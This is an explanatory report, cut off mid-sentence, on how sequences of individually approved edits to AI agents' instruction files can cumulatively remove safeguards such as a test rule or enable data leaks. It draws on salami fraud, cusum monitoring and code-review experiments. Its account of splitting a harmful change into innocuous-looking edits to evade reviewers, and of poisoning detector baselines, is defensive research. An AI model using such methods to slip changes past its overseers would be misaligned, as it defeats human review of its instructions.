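# Catching cumulative shifts in an AI agent's instructions that no single reviewed edit reveals

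## How an agent's instructions are stored, changed and reviewed

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It takes a goal, breaks it into steps, runs a command or edits a file, checks the result and adjusts its plan. Before it starts, it reads its standing instructions, which are plain text, mostly in ordinary English. They cover anything from the command that runs a project's tests to the private information the agent must not disclose.

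People often edit an agent's instructions a few lines at a time, and in careful projects a second person approves each edit. Even if each edit is reasonable, together they can change the instructions in a way nobody would have approved as a single edit. A *cumulative shift* is a change, produced by several edits together, in what the instructions make an agent do.

### The texts that steer an agent

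A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a user's messages to set how a model behaves. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company starts every conversation in its Claude apps with one and updates it periodically. It publishes one version of the core prompt for current models and keeps others private, including those for chats with web search on. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Willison (2026) compared two successive published versions. The newer version had a conspicuous, long new section on copyrighted material. An automated summary of the comparison also listed removed rules, including one against inviting users to keep a conversation going.

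Most of the other texts are *instruction files*, text files that an agent reads as standing instructions. For programming work, the usual one sits in the project's repository, the shared folder that holds the code and its history. It is called either AGENTS.md, a format that agents from several companies read, or CLAUDE.md, after Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census, reports that Claude Code has also supported AGENTS.md since September 2026. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, according to its website. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,923 repositories that configure coding agents and found that an instruction file was often the only way a project steered its agent.

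*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 2,303 instruction files and found them generally long and difficult to read. The median Claude Code file had 485 words, and its readability score was in the range of academic or legal documents.

A single agent may read several of these files at once. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes four levels of CLAUDE.md: one for a whole organisation, one for all of a user's projects, one that a team shares through the repository, and a private one for a single user in a single project. Claude Code joins the files it finds into one text, and if two rules contradict each other, the model may follow either. The model treats the files as context, so they do not bind the agent as a permission setting would. It follows specific instructions more reliably than vague ones, so changing a rule's wording can matter as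 much as changing the rule itself.

A skill file, SKILL.md, holds instructions for one type of task, such as a legal review. According to the format's website, Agent Skills, the agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup, and reads the rest when a task matches. An edit to that short description can therefore change whether the agent reads the rest of the file for a given task.

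Memory files are notes that carry over from one session to the next. In Claude Code, the model writes them itself on the user's machine, and the feature is on by default. Personality files, usually called SOUL.md, set tone and character. OpenClaw, a personal agent with access to its owner's messages and files, loads one at the start of every session, according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*. Nous Research puts the same kind of file first in the system prompt of its Hermes agent. Personality files can also contain safety rules, so someone who trims one can delete a safety rule. OpenClaw advises users to keep operating rules in AGENTS.md and use SOUL.md for voice and style, but OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* has a section of boundaries, including one against leaking private things into shared spaces.

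### Who can change them

In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) list four ways an agent's instructions can be edited: a person writes the edit, a person asks the agent to write it, the agent writes it unasked, or another program with sufficient privileges writes it. They judge the vast majority of edits benign, so any check has to pick out the rare bad change from many routine ones. Whether a second person reviews an edit before the agent acts on it depends mostly on where the file is stored.

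| Text | Who usually edits it | Does a reviewer see the edit first? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company or developer running the product | Only inside the company; outsiders may see a published version later |
| AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a repository | Project members and their agents; outsiders by proposal | Yes, if the project requires it |
| A user's private CLAUDE.md | The user, or the agent on request | No |
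| Skill files | Their authors, the user, the agent | Only where they sit in a repository that requires review |
| Memory files | Mostly the agent | No |
| SOUL.md | The user and the agent | No |

In the SOUL.md template, the agent is encouraged to keep updating the file and asked to tell the user about any change. If the agent complies, the user learns of a change after it is made. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in a private repository as a backup, but the suggested routine records and uploads every change without an approval step.

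Repository instruction files can also include rules for maintaining the files themselves. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* found such rules in 52.7% of the repositories it studied. Editing one of these rules could change how later edits are made.

### One edit, from diff to merge

Suppose a contributor wants the agent to write single quotes in code. The change follows the usual stages in GitHub's *About pull requests*. The contributor works on a branch, which is a separate line of development, or, if they are an outsider without write access, on a full copy called a fork. They add a sentence to AGENTS.md and save it as a *commit*, one recorded change to a set of files under version control. They then open a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the commit into the main version. Colleagues comment, the contributor amends the sentence, someone approves it and someone merges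 it. From then on, any agent that starts a session on the updated repository reads the new sentence.

The reviewer works from the *diff*, the lines added and removed between two versions of a file. On GitHub, which hosts the projects in these studies, the diff has its own tab beside the discussion, the commits and the results of automated checks, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*. Git, the version-control program GitHub uses, shows three unchanged lines around each change by default, according to Git's *diff-context-options* (2025). A reviewer can open the full file, but the procedure doesn't call for it.

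The reviewer of an instruction edit sees the new sentence, the lines around it and any reason the contributor gave. They don't see most of the file, earlier edits to the same rule, the private instruction files and memory that the agent will also read, or how the agent's behaviour will change. A change to program code would trigger automated tests, but *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) argues that changes to instruction files don't. Changes to these files also rarely arrive alone, so the new sentence may be a small part of a much larger pull request.

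In *per-change review*, a reviewer approves or rejects each edit by looking mainly at its diff. GitHub records approvals the same way. When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub stores the state of the diff at that moment, which GitHub's *About protected branches* describes as the set of changes the reviewer approved. The approval therefore covers the changes rather than the whole file, unless the file is new and the diff contains all of it. GitHub's compare page can show two recorded versions side by side, but nobody has to view it before a merge.

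Even this much review is optional. Administrators choose whether a project requires approvals, and by default they are exempt from the requirement. They can also require a designated "code owner" to approve changes to particular files, which would suit AGENTS.md well. A project can also require that every change go through a pull request without requiring that anyone review it. GitHub announced this option in *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021). *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* examined 2,870 pull requests that touched instruction files in 2,246 popular repositories and found that review was largely absent and, where it happened, superficial.

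### How a test rule disappears

In an invented project where review works as intended, the team reads its whole AGENTS.md and approves it. One rule, under the heading "Finishing a task", is "Run the full test suite before finishing, and fix any failures." Another, about thirty lines below under "Pull requests", is "Note in the description which tests passed." Both are ordinary, and the sample file on the AGENTS.md site has testing rules much like the first. Over the following months, four different people each open a pull request that edits the testing rule, and each pull request is approved.

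1. A contributor has waited ten minutes for tests to run after correcting a typo in the documentation. The diff removes the rule and adds "Run the full test suite before finishing, unless only documentation changed, and fix any failures." This is a sensible exception.
2. A colleague is shortening the file. The diff removes that sentence and adds "If code changed, run the relevant tests and fix any failures." The description promises tighter wording with no change in meaning. But "the full test suite" has become "the relevant tests", and the agent now decides which those are.
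3. A third person wants everything about testing in one place. The diff removes the sentence from "Finishing a task" and adds it, word for word, under "Pull requests", directly above the line about noting which tests passed. Since the wording is identical, the reviewer has little to object to. Under the new heading, though, an agent could take the rule to cover only work that ends in a pull request.
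4. Someone notices two neighbouring lines about tests. The diff removes "If code changed, run the relevant tests and fix any failures", and the description reads "remove duplicate". The three lines of context show the surviving line right beside the deleted one, which makes the explanation look correct.

Here are the relevant parts of the first file and the last.

| First version | Last version |
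|---|---|
| *Finishing a task* | *Finishing a task* |
| Run the full test suite before finishing, and fix any failures. | |
| Summarise what changed. | Summarise what changed. |
| *Pull requests* | *Pull requests* |
| Start the title with the package name. | Start the title with the package name. |
| Note in the description which tests passed. | Note in the description which tests passed. |

A direct comparison of the two files shows one deleted line. An agent can satisfy the remaining line by truthfully reporting that it ran no tests. This diff is smaller than three of the four diffs that produced it, and much easier to judge. If someone had proposed it in a single pull request, a reviewer would have asked why the agent should stop running the tests.

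It is hard to say which of the four reviewers made a mistake. The second could have questioned the word "relevant". The fourth looks careless in hindsight, but "run the relevant tests" and "note which tests passed" do look similar under one heading. Nobody would have called the second line a duplicate when the original rule was thirty lines away and required the full suite. The earlier edits made the last one look harmless, and the fourth diff did not show them.

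Routine maintenance produces edits like these. Anthropic advises users to keep each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because longer files reduce adherence, and to remove outdated or conflicting instructions from time to time. The advice is sound, and it gives honest people an ongoing reason to shorten, regroup and delete instructions. The final text also doesn't determine what any particular agent will do. Some agents may keep running the tests even though the instructions no longer require it.

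### Accident, plan or missed edit

What happened to the test rule is accidental drift. Four people each solved a small problem, and none of them wanted the outcome.

Now suppose that one person did want the deletion, expected a reviewer to refuse it as a single edit, and so split it into steps. The four diffs could be identical to the accidental ones. A deliberate series of small edits like this is usually called a salami attack when the total is harmful. A reviewer cannot tell it from the accident by reading the file, since the difference lies in what the author intended. Someone with a plan can also watch which edits get through and shape the next one accordingly, while colleagues tidying a file have no reason to. A check that reliably finds accidents may therefore do much worse against a person who knows how the check works.

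A single bad edit that escapes review is a different problem from a cumulative shift, although it can leave exactly the same file behind. An administrator might delete the test rule directly, or a colleague might approve the deletion without reading it. One diff then contains the whole harm, and the remedy is to make sure somebody reads it. Such an incident is evidence of missing or careless review, not evidence that careful per-change review fails, so citing it as an example of drift is a mistake.

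Even if every reviewer does the job properly, an agent's instruction file can still go wrong through a cumulative shift. Why does approving each edit give so little assurance about their combined effect, and what could a project check instead to notice the shift before its agents act on it?

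## Why checking each change does not limit the total

Embezzlers were adding up small thefts into large ones decades before AGENTS.md files existed. In a salami attack on a bank, a thief takes many amounts, each too small for its owner to bother about. The National Institute of Justice's *Computer Crime*, a 1989 manual for US investigators, describes this as "taking small slices without noticeably reducing the whole". Security specialists disagree about the origin of the name, and Kabay's *Salami Fraud* gives two explanations: the thief slices the data thin, as one slices a salami, or builds something large out of scraps, as one makes a salami. *The first salami attack* (2007), a blog post asking readers for the earliest documented case, ends with a reference to Thomas Whiteside's 1978 book *Computer Capers*.

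The best-known version involves rounding. A bank adds 2.6% interest to a balance of $15.86 and gets $16.27236. It credits $16.27, which leaves a remainder of $0.00236. Normally, the program carries these remainders forward from account to account and adjusts a balance by a cent whenever they add up to a cent. In the fraud, it pays them to the programmer instead. In the National Institute of Justice's worked example, eighteen accounts yield three cents, so 180,000 accounts would yield $300 each time the program ran. Every customer's balance is still within a cent of the right figure, and the grand total is exactly right, so checking that total would not expose the fraud. An auditor would have to read the program or recalculate the interest on the programmer's own account.

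The manual also notes that nobody had reported a proven case of it. Other popular stories are no better supported. *The Growth of High-Tech Crime* mentions a programmer who allegedly took fractions of pennies from a New York bank in 1967, but nobody was convicted. Snopes' *The Salami Technique* tells a story about employees at a New York garment firm who diverted two cents a week from each colleague's pay into their own tax withholding. Kabay tells much the same story without names or dates. Word Spy's *salami attack* quotes a 1992 article about a hacker who boasted of skimming $200,000 from Citibank, a penny or so per account, but the bank had no evidence of the theft and the reporters couldn't confirm it.

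Kabay describes cases that reached the courts. In January 1993 a federal grand jury in Florida charged four executives of a rental-car franchise with defrauding at least 47,000 customers. According to the charges, they had altered the billing program to add five gallons to the capacity of each car's tank, so anyone who returned a car without filling it overpaid by $2 to $15. This case best fits the name "salami", though it is an indictment and not a conviction. In 1997 a Maryland court sentenced a Taco Bell worker who had made his till record $2.99 items as one-cent items. He pocketed $2.98 each time, which was nearly the whole price and not a small slice of it.

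### Two ways small edits combine

Suppose reviewers could measure how much each edit to an instruction file changed the agent's behaviour, and they rejected any edit that scored 5 or more. Twenty edits of 4 would all pass, and together they could change the behaviour by 80. In general, *n* edits that each stay under a limit *t* can total almost *n* times *t*. Nobody limits *n*, because people keep editing a file for as long as they use it.

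A stricter limit on each edit doesn't help much. To hold twenty edits to a total of 5, reviewers would have to reject any edit above 0.25, which would stop most useful work. Even then, the twenty-first edit could take the total past 5.

The figure of 80 assumes that every edit moves the agent in the same direction. If each edit were equally likely to move it either way, twenty edits of 4 would typically leave the agent about 18 from where it started, because the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of edits. Someone with a plan would choose edits that all go the same way. Edits can also share a direction by accident, for example when people keep trimming files to keep them short.

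In other cases the harm needs several conditions at once, so the effects of the edits don't add up. For example, suppose a charity uses an agent to draft its letters. One edit allows the agent to put donors' details in drafts. A second tells it to save drafts in a shared folder. A third tells it to share that folder with the firm that designs the charity's leaflets. Donors' details reach the firm only when all three edits are in force, so there is no harm after the first or second edit, but there is after the third.

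Lowering the limit doesn't help here because the first two edits have no measurable effect on the harm. The last edit produces the whole effect, but a reviewer who reads "share the drafts folder with the design firm" in the diff has no particular reason to think about donors. The three edits could also have come in any order, so whoever makes the last one is likely to get the blame for all three. Researchers call a flaw in program code that still lacks one of its conditions an "immature vulnerability".

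Reading more carefully helps only to a point, because there are too many combinations of rules to check. A file with fifty rules contains 1,225 pairs of rules and 19,600 sets of three. Testing is also limited, because a tester is unlikely to find a program's hidden instructions without knowing the exact conditions that reveal them, according to the National Institute of Justice's manual. In 1998, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four men with installing chips that made petrol pumps overstate the amount delivered. According to Kabay, the pumps were accurate for purchases of exactly five or ten gallons, the amounts inspectors typically bought.

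The invented project that lost its test rule showed both patterns. The first two edits each loosened the rule a little, and the last two were harmful only in combination.

### Why "no difference" does not carry over

Reviewers usually compare two versions and decide whether the difference matters, without measuring it. If they judge version 1 to be as good as version 0, and version 2 to be as good as version 1, it follows that version 2 is as good as version 0 only if "no noticeable difference" is *transitive*, meaning that it carries over from one pair to the next, as "equal to" does.

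In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) argued that indifference between options isn't always transitive. The standard theory of the time assumed that it was. Luce pointed out that people can't discriminate perfectly between options, and built a theory in which indifference need not be transitive. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's illustration. Suppose someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. They can't tell any cup from the next, so they don't care which of the two they get, but they still prefer the first cup to the last.

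Luce called the resulting pattern of preferences a *semiorder*. In its simplest form, each option *x* has a value *u(x)*, and there is a fixed threshold δ, the smallest difference that matters to the person choosing. They prefer *x* to *y* exactly when

*u(x) > u(y) + δ*

and otherwise they are indifferent. The logicians Scott and Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options, preferences can be written this way exactly when they meet three conditions:

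- No option is preferred to itself.
- If *w* is preferred to *x*, and *y* to *z*, then *w* is preferred to *z* or *y* is preferred to *x*.
- If *w* is preferred to *x*, and *x* to *y*, then for any fourth option *z*, either *w* is preferred to *z* or *z* is preferred to *y*.

None of the three implies that indifference carries over.

Now let δ be 5, and suppose each edit makes an instruction file worse by 4, so that successive versions have values of 0, −4, −8 and so on. Each version is within 5 of the previous one, so a reviewer who compares only consecutive versions will approve every edit, however many there are. But the third version is 8 below the first, so the same reviewer would object after the second edit if they compared the current file with the original.

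*Transitive indistinguishability and approximate measurement with standard finite ratio scale representations* (2006) shows that "no difference" does carry over when people measure each object against a fixed standard scale instead of comparing objects with each other. If we weigh the sugar in every cup to the nearest 0.1 g and call two cups the same when their readings match, then whenever cup A matches cup B and cup B matches cup C, A also matches C, because all three have the same reading. Most neighbouring cups will still match, but a few pairs will fall on either side of a rounding boundary, and their readings will show the sugar going up. For a project, the nearest thing to a fixed standard is an *approved baseline*, a fixed earlier version that somebody reviewed as a whole.

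### Keeping a running total

Factories have the same problem when a machine goes slightly out of adjustment. The traditional tool is the Shewhart chart, which plots each measurement against limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the normal average. (A standard deviation is the typical size of the random variation.) The chart tests each reading on its own, much as a reviewer checks each diff on its own. If the average moves by one standard deviation and stays there, nearly every reading still falls inside the limits. Bourazas (2026) explains in a university lecture, *Statistical Process Control*, that such a chart ignores the useful information in recent readings.

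The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the *cumulative sum*, or cusum. In its one-sided form, it keeps a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

*x*ₜ is the latest reading, measured in standard deviations above normal, and *S* starts at 0. Subtracting the allowance *k* from each reading keeps ordinary variation from building up. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents a run of low readings from offsetting later high ones. The alarm goes off when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit *h*.

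If *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 and every reading is exactly 1, the total starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 with each reading. After ten readings it equals the limit of 5, and the eleventh takes it to 5.5 and sets off the alarm. A Shewhart chart with its limit at 3 would never signal, because no reading exceeds 1.

Real readings vary, so statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives these figures for charts that watch for movement in both directions, with the same *k* and *h*:

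| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart: average readings to an alarm | Cusum: average readings to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370.40 | 465.44 |
| 0.5 | 155.22 | 38.00 |
| 1 | 43.89 | 10.38 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 2.01 |

The cusum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large shifts, so factories often run both. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that a cusum with *k* set to half the size of a chosen shift detects that shift with the shortest average delay of any chart with the same rate of false alarms.

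The textbook chapter also works through fifteen simulated readings. The first seven come from a process that averages 50 and the other eight from one that averages 56.5, with a standard deviation of 5 throughout. No reading falls outside the Shewhart limits, but the cusum signals at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the change. Bourazas gives a rule that estimates the start of a shift as the reading after the total was last zero. For a project, that would roughly suggest which edit to start rereading from. The estimate can be well off, since in the chapter's example the rule points to the second reading, six before the real change.

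As long as a cusum raises no alarm, the sum of any *n* readings can be at most *h* + *nk*. With the values above, twenty readings can total at most 15, compared with 60 on a chart that accepts any reading up to 3. For a hundred readings, the limits are 55 and 300. The cusum's limit is much lower, but it still grows with the number of edits. A steady reading of 0.5, for example, never raises *S* above zero. Setting *k* to 0 would prevent this, but then random variation alone would carry the total increasingly far from zero. To limit the total regardless of the number of edits, a project has to limit the distance from a fixed starting point directly.

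A cusum also does little about joint effects. The charity's three edits would give two readings of zero and then a large one. The cusum would have no evidence to accumulate before the last edit, and a Shewhart chart detects a single large reading at least as quickly.

### A baseline that moves

Whether checking each edit limits the total change depends on which version the edit is compared with. A reviewer who works from diffs compares each edit with the previous version, and once they approve it, the new version becomes the baseline for the next edit.

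A well-studied example from computer security is the network anomaly detector, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. Because normal traffic changes, operators retrain the detector on newer data, some of which may come from an attacker. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this problem in *Antidote*, using a detector based on principal component analysis, which summarises the main patterns in data. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), they found that an attacker who added only moderate amounts of misleading traffic to the training data substantially improved the chance that a later attack would escape detection. The detector still worked as designed, but the baseline it compared traffic against had shifted. Rubinstein and colleagues also built a version using robust statistics, which limit the influence of unusual data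 points, and the misleading traffic had little effect on it.

How quickly a baseline can move depends on how much past data it keeps. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a simple detector that measures distance from the average of its past data. If the detector keeps all its past data, the number of misleading points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the average. If it keeps only a fixed number of points, the number needed grows only in proportion to that distance. Outside constraints, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic, can put a strict upper limit on how far the average moves. But a detector that keeps all its past data is slow to adapt to legitimate change.

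Per-change review is at the far end of this range. It keeps only one past version, so each approved version becomes the new baseline. The comparison with network detectors is loose, since a person reading English isn't computing an average and may well remember what the file used to say. But a reviewer who joined last month wouldn't remember, and the procedure provides only the previous version.

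A fixed baseline has its own drawbacks. The National Institute of Justice's manual recommends comparing a suspect data file with its "father and grandfather copies", the versions one and two generations back. It also warns that people often make authorised changes to a program without updating the safe copy, until a comparison shows so many differences that the results are hard to use. A clever culprit may alter the safe copy too.

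So a project has to approve a new baseline now and then, and this can bring the original problem back more slowly. Suppose a team re-approves its file every three months and accepts any version that is less than 5 away from the last approved one. Over a year, four approvals can let through a shift of almost 20. The team can prevent this by also comparing each version with the first approved one. There is less evidence about occasional updates than about continuous ones. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that many operators rebuild their detectors periodically from archived data, while the earlier attack studies on industrial systems focused on detectors that learn continuously.

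### What the theory leaves open

The arithmetic is sound, but it requires a number for each edit, and it is not obvious that edits to prose can be measured that way. In measurement theory, this is the *representation problem*: before assigning numbers to things, one has to show that the numbers preserve the relations that matter between them. Weight meets this requirement because a balance shows which of two objects is heavier. For sentences in an instruction file, it is hard even to say what the relation would be. One edit might make an agent more careful with money and less careful with private data, and anyone scoring it with a single number would have to decide how much the gain offsets the loss.

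The same edit can also have different effects in different files. Whether "Save drafts in the shared folder" is harmless depends on who can open the folder, so its *x*ₜ can't be a property of the sentence alone. People have computed drift scores on instruction files anyway, but whether those scores reflect changes in meaning should be tested.

A cusum's published run lengths also apply only if readings are independent, and edits often aren't. One person may tidy a file in five pull requests in a week, all in the same style. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings on average gives one every 38 when each reading is moderately correlated with the one before. A statistician can correct for this by modelling the correlation first, but that requires a long record of ordinary edits, which a young project doesn't have.

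Someone also has to choose *h*. In Bourazas's tables for a one-sided chart with *k* = 0.5, raising *h* from 3.502 to 5.071 increases the average gap between false alarms from 200 readings to 1,000. If every reading is 1, the alarm then comes at the eleventh reading instead of the eighth. Whether it is worth allowing three more bad edits to get a fifth as many false alarms depends on what the agent could do in the meantime, which no formula includes.

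The frequency of false alarms also depends on how many files are monitored. At the textbook chapter's rate of one false alarm in about 465 readings, a project that edits its file three times a week would see one roughly every three years. A company with a hundred such files would see one about every eleven days. A false alarm in a factory can stop a production line, while here someone would only have to reread a file that is typically a few hundred words long. That is a reason to choose a sensitive setting, at least until repeated false alarms lead the reviewer to start skimming.

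## Experiments on human reviewers

A limit on each edit works only if reviewers notice when an edit exceeds it. Researchers test how often reviewers notice problems by planting a flaw in a piece of work and counting how many reviewers spot it. Nearly all these experiments use program code, where researchers can prove that the flaw exists and mark each review right or wrong. But edits to an instruction file rarely have a right answer that everyone accepts.

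### Flaws in plain sight

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, 2013). None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

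Finding a given vulnerability may therefore take several reviewers, which makes manual review expensive. If each reviewer independently had a one-in-three chance of noticing a flaw, it would take eight of them to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. These developers also had an advantage over most reviewers because they knew to look for security problems.

In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. At least three years of professional programming experience was reported for 105 of them. The change was about 140 lines long and failed to check something that users typed in, which the reviewers didn't know at first. Each participant saw one of two versions. In one, the unchecked text went straight into a database query, a weakness that textbooks describe.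 In the other, an employee could ask to buy a negative number of holiday days, and the program would pay them instead of charging them. The visible code contained everything a reviewer needed to spot either flaw.

Participants found the textbook flaw much more readily than the negative number. The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Many who had missed it the first time now found it, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still didn't.

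In an instruction file, the textbook case would be a new sentence telling the agent to ignore its safety rules. The edit that replaced "the full test suite" with "the relevant tests" is more like the negative number, because it looks normal until someone thinks through a case where it goes wrong.

Since the same people looked twice in that experiment, the second look may have helped as much as the warning. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 participants to different instructions before a single review. Participants reviewed a change of 160 lines of Java that registered new website users and had two flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that experts have long considered unsafe. Two security engineers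 who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

| Instructions to the reviewer | People | Found the logged password | Found the unsafe algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

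Counting both flaws together, the first group made 8 of 66 possible finds (12%), and the other three groups made 127 of 234 (54%). Braz and colleagues conclude that reviewers who were thinking about security were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The difference in catch rates is smaller, though still large.

A single sentence of instruction produced nearly all of the improvement. Neither checklist added a significant further gain, even though both contained items that matched the two flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, maintainers who want better review of their AGENTS.md could start by asking reviewers one specific question, such as whether the edit lets the agent do anything it couldn't do before.

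Nine people in the first group said they missed the logged password because they were concentrating on something other than security. Another assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment. One person who had been told to look for security issues missed the unsafe algorithm because they expected that "this could be configured in another part of the software". A reviewer of instructions can easily assume, in the same way, that another rule covers the case. The person who approved the "remove duplicate" edit to the test rule, for example, thought the remaining line made the deleted one unnecessary.

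These catch rates may not match those in a real project. The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code for a $5 donation to charity, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment didn't finish it. A project's own reviewers know the program and will have to deal with any flaws they miss. On the other hand, every change in the experiment contained flaws, while most edits to an agent's instructions are harmless. A reviewer who has asked the same pointed question fifty times and found nothing may stop taking it seriously.

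### What reviewers pay attention to

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied code review at Microsoft through interviews, surveys and hundreds of review comments. Managers and programmers gave finding defects as the main reason for reviewing, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. Reviewers more often suggested ways to improve the code, and reviews also helped colleagues keep up with each other's work. Reviewers had the most difficulty understanding the change and the reasons for it.

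Reviewers bring up security even less often. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws. That could mean that the flaws were rare or that reviewers seldom noticed them. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that most developers didn't mention security when they described what they look for in a review, though they called it important when asked about it. The developers also found it hard to see how separate parts of a program might interact to cause a security problem.

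A file's position on the screen also matters. GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022) analysed review comments on 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. They found that files near the top received more comments than those further down, even after allowing for factors such as the number of lines added.

Fregnan and colleagues then ran an experiment with 106 participants, who reviewed a change with two unrelated defects in different files. Some participants saw one of these files first and the other last, and the rest saw them in the opposite order. Position made no difference for one defect. For the other, the odds of finding it (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it) were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if half the reviewers found the defect when its file came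 first, about 26% would find it when the file came last.

*Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that most studies of file order count comments, and that a file can attract many comments without anyone finding its defects. It therefore compares file position with later bug fixes. The 2022 experiment measured detection directly, but it used only two defects and found no effect for one of them.

A reviewer may have to find an instruction edit among dozens of files in a larger pull request. In an alphabetical list, AGENTS.md would usually appear near the top and a skill file in a "skills" folder near the bottom. Moving instruction files to the top takes little effort, so it may be worth doing even if position turns out to have only a small effect.

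Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared past code reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system, that had caught a security defect with reviews that had let one through. Reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the change was spread over more directories or when the file had a longer commit history. The second result matters here because a cumulative shift needs a file that people edit often. But defects in such files may be harder to catch because the files are more complicated, and a comparison of past reviews can't rule that out.

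### Flaws that need one more condition

In Braz and colleagues' experiments, a careful reader could find the flaw in the change itself. That isn't always possible, because a change may add only the last missing condition of an immature vulnerability whose other conditions are elsewhere in the program.

Wu and Lu, of the University of Minnesota, introduced that term in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. The charity's first two edits left the equivalent in its agent's instructions. Wu and Lu studied the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Volunteers and companies around the world submit changes to it, called patches, usually by email. A maintainer responsible for the relevant part of the kernel decides whether to accept each patch.

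The main example is a flaw called use-after-free. A program borrows a piece of memory, uses it and then releases it so that other parts of the program can use it. If the program uses the memory again after releasing it, it may read or overwrite data that another part has stored there. The flaw has three conditions: the program releases the memory, it uses the memory, and the use comes after the release. A program can meet the first two for years without harm, as long as it doesn't meet the third.

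In one real case, a kernel contributor added a line that released memory after an error, which is normally good practice. But another part of the kernel already released the same memory when that error occurred, so it was released twice. The flaw stayed in the kernel for five years.

To see how common such cases were, the researchers went through a public catalogue of kernel vulnerabilities and looked for the patches that had introduced and fixed each one. Patches of fewer than 30 lines, written to fix minor problems, had introduced 9.8% of these vulnerabilities, and the researchers collected 138 examples. None of the contributors had meant any harm. Wu and Lu attribute most of the failures to the complexity of the code and only 9.4% to carelessness.

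All 138 patches got past review, so on their own they can't show how often review works. For that, the researchers compared use-after-free flaws that maintainers had blocked during review with ones they had let through, between January 2015 and August 2020. They defined the catch rate as

*caught / (caught + missed)*

The baseline catch rate was 56.6%. For the type of flaw that reviewers found hardest, it was 19.4%.

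Wu and Lu describe these figures as upper limits, because some of the flaws that maintainers missed are still undiscovered and so aren't counted. But the figures are upper limits only if the researchers counted every flaw that maintainers caught. They might have missed cases where a maintainer spotted a problem and the contributor sent a better version, so the true rate could be higher. The figures also cover only accidental flaws of a single type, so they are at best a rough guide to how often maintainers would catch deliberate ones.

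The kernel's maintainers have reason to leave immature vulnerabilities alone. They receive more than 400 emailed bug reports a day, and their rules require a patch for a stable version to fix a real bug, not prevent a future one. The owner of an instruction file faces the same choice on a smaller scale. A rule against ever sharing the drafts folder would have protected the charity's donors, but before the third edit it would have looked like needless length.

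Missing context should be easier to supply for instructions than for the kernel, because a typical instruction file takes only a couple of minutes to reread. The kernel has more than 28 million lines of code, which nobody can reread before approving a patch. But the last condition may be in a skill file, the agent's memory or the settings of a shared folder, and then rereading AGENTS.md wouldn't reveal it.

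### The patches sent to Linux maintainers

Wu and Lu also wanted to show that someone could add the missing condition on purpose. They called such a patch, which fixes a minor problem but introduces a worse one, a "hypocrite commit." In August 2020 they emailed several patches to kernel maintainers under false names.

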